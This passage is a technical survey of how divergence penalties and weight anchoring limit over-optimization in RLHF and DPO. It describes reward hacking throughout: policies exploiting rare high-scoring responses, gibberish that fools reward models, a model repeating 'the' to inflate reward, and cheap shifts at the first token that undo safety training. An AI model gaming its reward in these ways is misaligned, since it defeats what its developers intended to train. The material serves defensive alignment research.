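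The reverse KL penalty is only partly responsible for the loss of variety often attributed to it. At the exact optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the maximization of expected reward, which the KL term opposes.

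*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a weak penalty fails to preserve variety when the network cannot represent the exact optimum. For example, a varied policy might be 1 nat from the reference and give valid answers 98% of the time, while a narrow one is 5 nats away and gives valid answers 99% of the time. The narrow policy has the higher penalized reward whenever β is below 0.0025. More generally, any gain in validity outweighs any loss of variety if β is small enough.

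### Chi-squared preference optimization

The strongest theoretical case for chi-squared comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They ask how far one can trust a reward model on a policy other than the one that supplied its training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the core of the answer:

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under π_ref

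Suppose the reward model's only error is to overrate by 100 points an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. Its root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.1, which looks acceptable. If the optimized policy produces the exploit 1% of the time, the average error rises to 1.0. The χ² divergence is then about 100, which makes the bound about 1.0 as well. The KL divergence is only 0.082, too small to reveal the problem. The problem is worst when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, and Rényi penalties are another option in that case.

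Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β ln *u* as the policy's implied reward. Their version, χPO, uses β(*u* + ln *u*) instead, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, so the formula for the implied reward always applies. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than about 1 + *R*/β times as likely as before. Under KL alone, the limit is about *e*^(*R*/β). With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and 22,000.

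Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any rival policy. With high probability, the trained policy's expected true reward falls short of the rival's by at most a constant multiple of

*V* *e*^(2*R*) √( *C* ln(*N*/*q*) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, *N* the number of candidate policies, *q* the allowed chance of failure and *V* a limit on the implied rewards. *C* is 1 + χ² for the rival and measures how poorly the data cover it. A rival that always gives a response with a reference probability of 50% has a *C* of 2. One that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a *C* of a million, so matching it to the same accuracy takes 500,000 times as much data. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the worst-covered candidate policy, even when the rival is well covered.

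In an example from the paper, the reference policy gives a safe response half of the time and each of two risky responses with probability 1/(2*n*). The safe response is worth ½, one risky response is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. The *n* comparisons may well include neither risky response, and the learner may then guess wrong about which is better. If it does, with *n* = 1,000 and a coefficient of 0.05, KL alone puts 96% of the probability on the worthless response, while the combined penalty puts 0.5% there. A larger coefficient helps KL, but even at its best coefficient, about 0.15, KL loses 0.03 of value relative to the safe response, compared with 0.003 for the combined penalty at 0.05.

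The guarantee holds only if the comparisons come from the reference policy, the set of candidates contains the ideal penalized policy, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their hidden rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this type for preferences in general. The best coefficient depends on *C* and on true rewards that nobody knows. The factor *e*^(2*R*) is about 22,000 when *R* is 5.

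The most important limitation for a designer is that the theorem defines "true reward" as whatever drives the labelers' choices. Its guarantee therefore covers mistakes from having too few comparisons, but not flaws in the labelers' preferences, such as a preference for flattery, which χPO will learn.

The experiments are small but informative. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline:

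| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods are tied. χPO does better when the penalty is too weak or training runs too long, partly because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO. The results are therefore evidence that chi-squared protects against a badly chosen coefficient, but much weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

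Wu, Shi and colleagues extend the theory to training that keeps collecting new comparisons. They prove that for any *f* that meets their conditions, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A constant in the bound depends on the divergence. It is 1 for reverse KL, less than 1 for the combination of chi-squared and KL, and at least 1 for forward KL.

That constant measures how strongly the policy reacts to errors in the estimated reward. Suppose a response is already 100 times as likely as under the reference, β is 1, and its score is too high by 0.01. Ignoring the small change in λ, the error raises the response's probability by about 1% under reverse KL and by 0.005% under their version of the combined penalty. Under forward KL, the probability roughly doubles or worse. In simulations with ten actions, the combined penalty also led to smaller shortfalls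 than KL. But each shortfall is measured against the best policy for that penalty, so a smaller one doesn't mean a higher true reward.

### Charging less for words of similar meaning

No f-divergence accounts for what the responses mean. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is given a picture of a small cat. The reference policy outputs "cat", one new policy outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". Under Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, both new policies are the same distance from the reference.

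The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move between tokens, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each move counts as the amount of probability times the distance between the two tokens, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. Na and colleagues measure the distance between tokens using the reference model's own token embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents tokens. If "kitten" is 0.2 from "cat" and "table" is 1 away, moving 80% of the probability from "cat" to "kitten" counts as 0.16, and moving it to "table" counts as 0.8. An exact calculation over a whole vocabulary would be too slow, so they smooth the problem and consider only the most likely tokens and each token's nearest neighbours. Each training step then takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

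They compared the penalties on a two-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2B, with a separately tuned coefficient for each. GPT-4 judged the outputs for 50 prompts, five times over:

| Penalty | Summaries: wins against the starting model | Summaries: wins against reverse KL | Dialogue: wins against the starting model | Dialogue: wins against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 85% | – | 83% | – |
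| Forward KL | 32% | 4% | 81% | 56% |
| Chi-squared | 90% | 54% | 80% | 34% |
| Wasserstein | 92% | 61% | 85% | 62% |

The Wasserstein penalty did best on both tasks, though its lead over reverse KL shrank to 53% against 47% on summaries with a seven-billion-parameter model. Chi-squared came second on summaries but last on dialogue, so theory alone is not enough reason to choose it. Forward KL may have collapsed on summaries because of how the penalty is estimated. Na and colleagues attribute the collapse to probability ratios that explode during training.

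These win rates measure output quality, and the Wasserstein penalty may not protect well against proxy error. Without the smoothing, the penalty is proportional to the probability moved, so it has no curvature, and each token's probability either stays put or moves entirely to the token with the highest reward minus β times the distance. The penalty doesn't depend on the destination's reference probability, so it is the same for an exploit that the reference almost never produces as for a common word at the same distance. Embeddings can also place opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" close together, so swapping them could reverse a sentence's meaning for only a small penalty.

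### Where in a response the KL goes

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the responses the policy generates. A policy can therefore change its behaviour a lot at one position and follow the reference everywhere else.

Suppose the reference policy declines a certain request 99% of the time, and its first token determines whether it declines. Training reverses the odds, so the new policy complies 99% of the time. This adds 4.5 nats to the KL divergence at the first token. If the new policy then continues as the reference would have after the same opening, the other 499 tokens of a 500-token answer add nothing, and the average is 0.009 nats per token. A mild change of style that raises the probability of one word from 50% to 60% at each of the 500 positions adds 10 nats, more than twice as much as the reversal, even though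 readers might not notice it.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in mathematical training without answer keys, where the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. A policy can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer. Changing a fixed share of the reasoning adds more KL the longer the reasoning is, while changing the few answer tokens adds little. To prevent the shortcut, the paper removes both the reward signal and the KL term from the answer tokens, so that training acts only on the reasoning.

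This kind of concentration appears in real models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their counterparts without safety training on harmful requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, and they conclude that most of the KL from safety training occurs there. The behaviour that safety training adds is likewise concentrated in those tokens.

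Training on mathematics also produces sparse changes. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change with DAPO, and more than 98% with SimpleRL, which is more tightly constrained. The changes were largest at the start of responses and rose again slightly at the end. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a KL penalty cannot be the cause of this sparsity.

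The team then swapped tokens between the two models. A small share from the trained model was enough to give the original model the gains of training, and a similarly small share from the original erased them. The few decisive changes were improvements in this case. But a low average KL over all positions is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, so developers who monitor KL should also check the positions where it is highest.

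When chi-squared is computed over whole responses, 1 + χ² multiplies across independent positions, whereas KL adds. A hundred shifts from 50% to 60% have a KL of 2.0 nats, nearly 25 times that of the one-in-a-million exploit. Their chi-squared is about 50, half that of the exploit. On long responses, however, chi-squared heavily penalizes even mild changes of style, because 500 such shifts multiply to more than 300 million. Na and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty that is summed over tokens, so it doesn't multiply this way. Their results therefore don't carry over directly to χPO.

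An early token also affects what text follows, and so how much KL the policy accumulates later. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the usual GRPO penalty ignores this effect, since it penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference. Their correction also penalizes each token for the departures that follow it. In their main test on mathematical problems, the correction helped the larger model find a correct answer within 16 attempts more often, and the policy drifted less.

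Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite for reasoning and agent tasks, which is to penalize each token separately. They find that including future departures doesn't help there, because the responses are long and the rewards reliable. Both papers use rewards that a program can check. The argument for the full sum is stronger with an unreliable reward model, because an opening token that leads into unfamiliar text then adds to the risk, but neither paper tests that case.

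## Checking whether the proxy's errors are too extreme for a KL penalty

KL divergence increases only slightly when an optimizer makes a rare response common. The higher the rare responses score, the more the optimizer can gain from this. If a few of them have enormous scores, even a strict KL penalty may not prevent the optimizer from favoring them.

A reward's distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than *e*^(−*ax*) for every positive *a*. Otherwise the tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws, such as one where the probability of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*², have heavy tails.

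### A large reward for almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that KL penalties can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any target for that reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the budget.

If the reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² under the reference, for every *t* above 1, then rewards above *t* average 2*t*. Raising the probability of exceeding *t* to 10/*t* increases the mean reward by about (10/*t*) × 2*t* = 20, whatever *t* is, and the KL divergence is about (10/*t*)(ln(10*t*) − 1).

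| *t* | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

The first row is the one-in-a-million exploit from the comparison of divergences, at the same 0.082 nats. A larger penalty coefficient doesn't help. Replacing 10 with 1,000 adds 2,000 to the mean reward, and the KL still falls towards zero as *t* grows.

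With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding *t* is *e*^(−*t*), the same move adds about 10 to the mean reward but also adds nearly 10 nats of KL divergence, however large *t* is. A cap on KL divergence therefore limits the gain. A penalty of β times the divergence limits it only if β is above 1, because below that the added reward exceeds the added penalty.

We can turn this into a policy for a language model by raising the probability of every response that scores above *t* by the same factor and lowering all the others in proportion. The KL between the new and original policies then equals the KL between their reward distributions.

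Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed under the reference, its mean cannot rise much when the KL is small. The policies in the table therefore have a high proxy reward but about the same true utility as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because no run will sample a one-in-a-trillion response. A real model with a length limit also has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and the theorem holds only approximately. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty coefficient, reward and KL would more likely grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a target. They argue that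 once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by using the same KL to improve quality.

They also produced the failure on purpose. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with its KL target set to 0.5, treated a reward model's score as the true utility, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often "the" appeared. At first the text was reasonable, with a few more uses of "the" than usual. Later the model wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This confirms that ordinary training can find such exploits when they are easy to reach, but it does not show how often real reward models have them.

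### Light tails are not enough

The paper has a positive theorem too. Suppose the proxy is the sum of true utility and an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Then the expected utility of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if utility and error are independent standard normal variables, the best policy raises the mean of each by 1/β, so half of every proxy gain is real. (The tails need to be somewhat lighter than exponential, or there is no best policy at small β.)

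Independence means that bad responses are no more likely than good ones to have large errors. Recent measurements make this doubtful. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more.

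Optimizing a proxy under a KL penalty can make a policy less accurate even when the proxy's scores have light tails. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are correct, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The incorrect responses' scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The optimal policy is then correct 59% of the time when the penalty's weight β is 1, 38% when β is 0.5, and 0.2% when β is 0.25. Accuracy falls because the wider spread of the incorrect scores matters more as the penalty weakens.

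*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed but vary most among the worst responses, a large enough N gives worse results than picking a response at random. This happened in one simulation even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

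Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the proxy's error and the true reward explains why researchers see over-optimization even with reward models whose tails look light. A tail check can therefore reveal one serious danger, but finding light tails doesn't make a weak KL penalty safe.

### How to check the tail

The check has three steps:

1. Sample many responses from the reference policy, on the prompts that training will use, and score them with the proxy.
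2. Inspect the highest scores with quantile plots and the Hill estimator.
3. Search for responses with extreme scores, and record how likely the reference is to produce each one.

A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with the values a normal or exponential distribution would give. If the points follow a straight line, the distributions match. On an exponential plot, a curve that keeps getting steeper at the right end suggests a heavy tail.

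The Hill estimator takes the *k* highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score down the list, the (*k* + 1)th:

*H* = (1/*k*) Σ ln( *x*ᵢ / *x*ₖ₊₁ )

For the 1/*t*² power law, *H* is about 0.5 at any small *k*. For an exponential tail, *H* keeps falling as *k* shrinks, from about 0.32 for the top 10% of scores to 0.18 for the top 1%. A plot of *H* against *k* that levels off is therefore the sign of a power law. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that a small *k* makes the estimate noisy, while a large *k* includes scores from outside the tail.

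Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such estimates mislead. Zhou used a related estimate, the tail index, which is positive for power laws, zero for exponential tails and negative for bounded ones. Three mistakes nearly produced false findings:

- Too few samples. With 2,000 prompts, only 100 scores were in the top 5%, and adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group.
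- Bounded scores. A toxicity classifier that outputs probabilities seemed to have a very heavy tail, with an index of 0.9 to 1.2. After conversion to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the index was between −0.18 and 0.
- A lucky threshold. Two models' tails seemed to differ at one of five thresholds. Zhou accepts an estimate only if it changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

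Even a reliable tail index estimate of zero doesn't prove that a tail is light, because lognormal tails are heavy and also have an index of zero. The quantile plots are therefore still needed.

### What the measurements show

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. So did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, and the Hill plot for those scores never levelled off. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama result matters most because a reference policy is much more like Llama than like a random generator.

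For the third step, they used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence it found scored 2.2377 on Starling, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama's own text, and had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or about 13.35 nats. Its mean reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019. The paper prints 0.02571, the result of adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that this exploit gains very little reward for its KL. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

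Dividing this sequence's extra reward by its improbability gives a threshold for β. Under the exponential rule for the best policy, the sequence could become more probable than a typical response of average reward only if β were below 1.9048/1,339.7, or about 0.0014. A developer can do the same calculation for every exploit that a search finds.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tails of reward scores for model outputs are close to normal, which also suggests light tails on ordinary text. However, searches can find much higher scores than sampling does. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that averaged at least 33.6 on a top-ranked reward model, compared with 17.5 for good answers. Under a KL penalty, the threat from such text depends on how unlikely the reference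 model is to write it.

A developer who can judge the true quality of some outputs can test more directly, without assuming independence, whether the highest-scoring outputs are better than average. Gui and colleagues compared the average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the average for all responses, using 13 reward models on five tasks. The top eighth was worse than average in 6 of the 65 cases, all in code generation. With a Starling 7B model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. That model family's light tail on ordinary text evidently didn't prevent this failure on code.

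### Bounding the reward

If a check finds a heavy tail, the simplest remedy is to cap each response's reward. A cap of 100 cuts the gain in the last row of the table from 20 to about 0.001. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and *R*, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in mean reward to *R* √(KL/2), so a small KL again means a small gain.

The cap must apply to each response, because capping the average reward makes the problem worse, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A policy can then reach nearly the highest possible value with almost no KL divergence from the reference, and diverging further only adds to the penalty. All near-optimal policies therefore have about the same utility as the reference.

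Capping the proxy makes it flat above the cap. A trading agent's true reward really is heavy-tailed, so capping profit removes its incentive to pursue the largest gains and avoid the largest losses. A cap probably does less harm to a chatbot, whose reward is only a rough stand-in to begin with. But a cap doesn't stop ordinary over-optimization. The exploit that reached 99.8% under reverse KL in the previous section, for example, had a score of only 1.

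### Limiting the Rényi divergence

Another remedy is to leave the reward alone and change the divergence. With *u* again as the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*), the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = ln( Σ π_ref(*y*) *u*^α ) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence, and at order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Higher orders penalize large probability ratios more heavily.

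Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that for any order above 1, a fixed Rényi budget ε limits the gain in mean reward to

*C* ( 2^(1/θ) (ε + *c*)^(1/θ) + 2 )

Here *C* is the scale of the rewards, *c* depends only on α and θ, and the probability of exceeding *t* must shrink at least as fast as *e*^(−*t*^θ), up to constants. When θ is below 1, this condition allows many heavy tails but not power laws. For the 1/*t*² law, the move in the table has a divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2 for every *t*. At order 3 the divergence rises with *t*, from 6.9 nats at 1,000 to 10.4 at 1,000,000. Hölder's inequality gives a finite limit for this law at any order above 2, but just fails to at order 2.

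The guarantee requires a fixed budget for divergence from the reference policy, which a penalty coefficient *β* doesn't provide. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds *t* with probability *e*^(−√*t*) under the reference policy. Conditioning that policy on exceeding *t* gives a new policy whose Rényi divergence from the reference is √*t* nats at every order. Its penalized reward is at least *t* − *β*√*t*, which grows without limit as *t* increases, however large *β* is.

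Zhang, Li and colleagues nevertheless used a penalty in their experiments, with a coefficient of 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, whose scores they made heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger gold reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. The result is encouraging, but part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises and the coefficient stayed the same.

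The guarantee also covers only the proxy reward, so it prevents runaway scores but doesn't make them accurate. It also shares chi-squared's drawback of limiting how probable rare good answers can become. At order 2, a budget of 4.6 nats lets the probability of a one-in-a-million solution rise to at most 1%, whereas the same KL budget would allow 38%.

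## Anchoring the weights or anchoring the outputs

A KL penalty compares two models' probabilities, so it limits changes in what the model writes. A developer can instead penalize changes in the model's weights. For small changes, both penalties are quadratic in the weight change δ, but they penalize different changes most heavily.

### From the Fisher matrix to the identity

The simplest weight penalty is L2-SP, a Tikhonov penalty centred on the starting weights (SP stands for "starting point"). Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, also penalizes the squared change in each weight, but multiplies it by an estimate of that weight's importance. With *F* as the Fisher matrix from the small-change formula for KL, the penalties are

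output penalty ≈ ½ β δᵀ*F*δ

EWC = ½ β Σ *F*ᵢᵢ δᵢ²

L2-SP = ½ β Σ δᵢ²

EWC keeps only the diagonal of *F*, and L2-SP replaces *F* with the identity matrix. The diagonal entry *F*ᵢᵢ is the mean squared slope of the log-probability along weight *i*, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights act together. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, *F* has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. An output penalty doesn't need the matrix, because comparing both models' probabilities on the same text includes all the interactions.

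Two toy models show what the approximations lose. In the first, a response's logit is the sum of two weights, as in the earlier example. In the second, it is 10*a* + 0.1*b*. In both, the response starts at a probability of 50% and β is 1.

| Change | Shift in logit | Output penalty | EWC | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model: both weights up by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| First model: one up by 0.1, the other down by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
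| Second model: *a* up by 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Second model: *b* up by 2 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2 |

Both weight penalties penalize the harmless change in the second row as much as the change in the first row, which does affect the response. L2-SP also penalizes moving *b* 10,000 times as much as moving *a*, though the effect on the response is the same. An optimizer under L2-SP will therefore make its changes through small moves in influential weights. EWC corrects for differences in influence, but not for interactions between weights.

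The output penalty has a different weakness: it covers only the prompts used to compute it. Suppose the logit on some other prompt is 10*b* instead. Raising *b* by 2 then changes that response's probability from 50% to nearly 100%, while the penalty on the training prompts is still 0.005. L2-SP's penalty of 2 looks excessive on the training prompts, but it would have prevented the damage here.

### Facts lost in fine-tuning

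Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared both kinds of penalty in a study of forgetting that involved no reward. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 16,000 short factual questions, such as which country a place is in. The model already knew half of the answers. They measured forgetting by testing the model on other facts it had known before fine-tuning, which they left out of the training data. Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

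Their output penalty, which they call self-distillation, uses a frozen copy of the model made after one pass over the known facts. Further training includes a forward KL penalty for departing from the copy's probabilities on the training examples.

| Method | Accuracy on known facts outside training | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (a pull towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
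| L2 penalty towards a snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Output penalty | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A much stronger EWC penalty raised the first figure to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. Kaplan and colleagues tried a range of strengths for EWC but report only one for the L2 penalty here, chosen so that its gradients matched the output penalty's in size. In a second experiment, stronger L2 penalties also reduced forgetting only by interfering with learning the new facts. EWC was at a disadvantage too, because it normally estimates each weight's importance on the old task's data. For a pretrained model that would be the pretraining data, but they used a sample of known facts instead.

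To explain the gap, they treat the model's factual knowledge as one large matrix *W*. Each subject *x* has a key *k*ₓ, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each answer *y* has a direction *u*_y. The logit of answer *y* for subject *x* is *u*_yᵀ*W**k*ₓ. One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, adds

Δ*W* = η (*u*ₐ − *ū*) *k*ⱼᵀ

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. For an old subject *h*, this changes the logit of answer *y* by

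η ⟨*u*_y, *u*ₐ − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*ⱼ, *k*ₕ⟩

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Teaching the model that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb46ee" is in Greece affects the answer for Milan much less. But the size of Δ*W* doesn't depend on the old subject's key, so an L2 penalty is the same for a damaging update and a harmless one of equal size.

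Experiments with invented places support this account. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model 10,000 of them at a time, with four kinds of name:

| Average similarity to real cities' keys | Drop in accuracy on known facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.45 (random identifiers) | 2.1 |
| 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 0.64 | 7.2 |
| 0.71 (recombined pieces of real names) | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the drop was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for random identifiers.

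A KL penalty measured only on the new questions would have the same blind spot as L2, since "Greece" becomes more likely by a similar amount for either invented name. But half of the training questions were about known facts, where a KL penalty can detect the spillover. The protection also extended to known facts outside training, probably because they were of the same four types, but it might not extend to abilities that have little in common with the training questions.

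Applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

Freezing part of the network is a stricter weight constraint. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, accuracy stayed at 93% on facts the model already knew but wasn't being trained on, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. This suits a developer who wants to change only the format of answers.

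### Anchoring a reward model's hidden states

Reward models are usually fine-tuned language models, and their mistakes are the proxy error that a policy later exploits. An output penalty is hard to apply when training a reward model, because the starting model gives no reward scores to stay close to. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead anchors the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token before its output. Its method, ANCHOR, runs a frozen copy of the starting model on the same responses and penalizes the squared difference between the two models' final-layer states.

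They tested it on a problem called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a large model learns from a small model's labels. In the main comparison, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned preferences from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, and then labelled further pairs for an eight-billion-parameter model. They measured how many more pairs the large model judged correctly than the small one, both on HelpSteer3 and on two datasets that neither had seen. In percentage points:

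| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Adapter of rank 8 instead of 16 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| L2-SP, coefficient 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| L2-SP, coefficient 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

The average gain on the two unfamiliar datasets is 3.1 points without an anchor, 6.9 with the better L2-SP setting and 8.1 with ANCHOR. L2-SP therefore provides about three quarters of ANCHOR's improvement over training without an anchor. The two methods are much closer here than in the forgetting experiment, and Le and colleagues also chose ANCHOR's coefficient on this same model and dataset.

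ANCHOR doesn't always help. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored model scored 2.6 points below the small model on Anthropic Helpful, whereas the unanchored model roughly matched the small one. Stronger anchoring also gave worse results, even though it kept the hidden states closer to the original.

These results measure the proxy's accuracy before anything optimizes it. Le and colleagues also tested one mild form of optimization, in which the reward model picks the best of four responses. Averaged over three training sets, ANCHOR picked the right one 2.2 points more often than the unanchored model. Choosing among four responses applies far less pressure than reinforcement learning, so we can't infer much from this about whether ANCHOR makes a reward model harder to exploit.

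### Averaging with the starting weights

A developer can also pull the weights back after training is over, by averaging them with the starting weights:

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

Lin, Lin and colleagues found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) that this simple step worked surprisingly well. The "alignment tax" is the loss of earlier abilities during RLHF. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B by repeatedly sampling 32 responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one that the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

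They then compared averaging with early stopping, L1 and L2 weight penalties, low-rank adapters, a penalty on changes in output probabilities and a moving average of the weights. Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, they also tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging was much more effective.

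This seems to conflict with the finding that an output penalty protects facts best, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test averaging, and the two studies used different output penalties. Lin and colleagues penalized the squared difference in probabilities, which barely changes when unlikely tokens become more or less likely.

They also tried mixing pretraining text into RLHF, using four times as much of it as RLHF data. This did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the sample, 400 million tokens or about 0.03% of the pretraining data, was too small to represent every ability. An output penalty measured on a narrow set of prompts has the same problem, whereas averaging doesn't depend on any choice of prompts.

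They argue that averaging works because the old and new tasks rely on overlapping kinds of features, especially in the lower layers, and the average combines the different features the two models use there. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They therefore divided the network into parts and gave each its own α, which improved the trade-off further.

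A method can trade off reward against forgetting well without protecting against proxy error. Averaging shortens every move by the same factor, while a Tikhonov penalty shortens moves in flat directions the most. In the three-direction example from the section on quadratic penalties, the best average lies 2% of the way from the start to the unrestrained optimum and has a true gain of 0.02, compared with 0.455 for the best penalty. Averaging does better on a shorter run. After 24 gradient steps the true gain is −0.035, and averaging halfway back to the start raises it to 0.27, but stopping after four steps gives 0.498.

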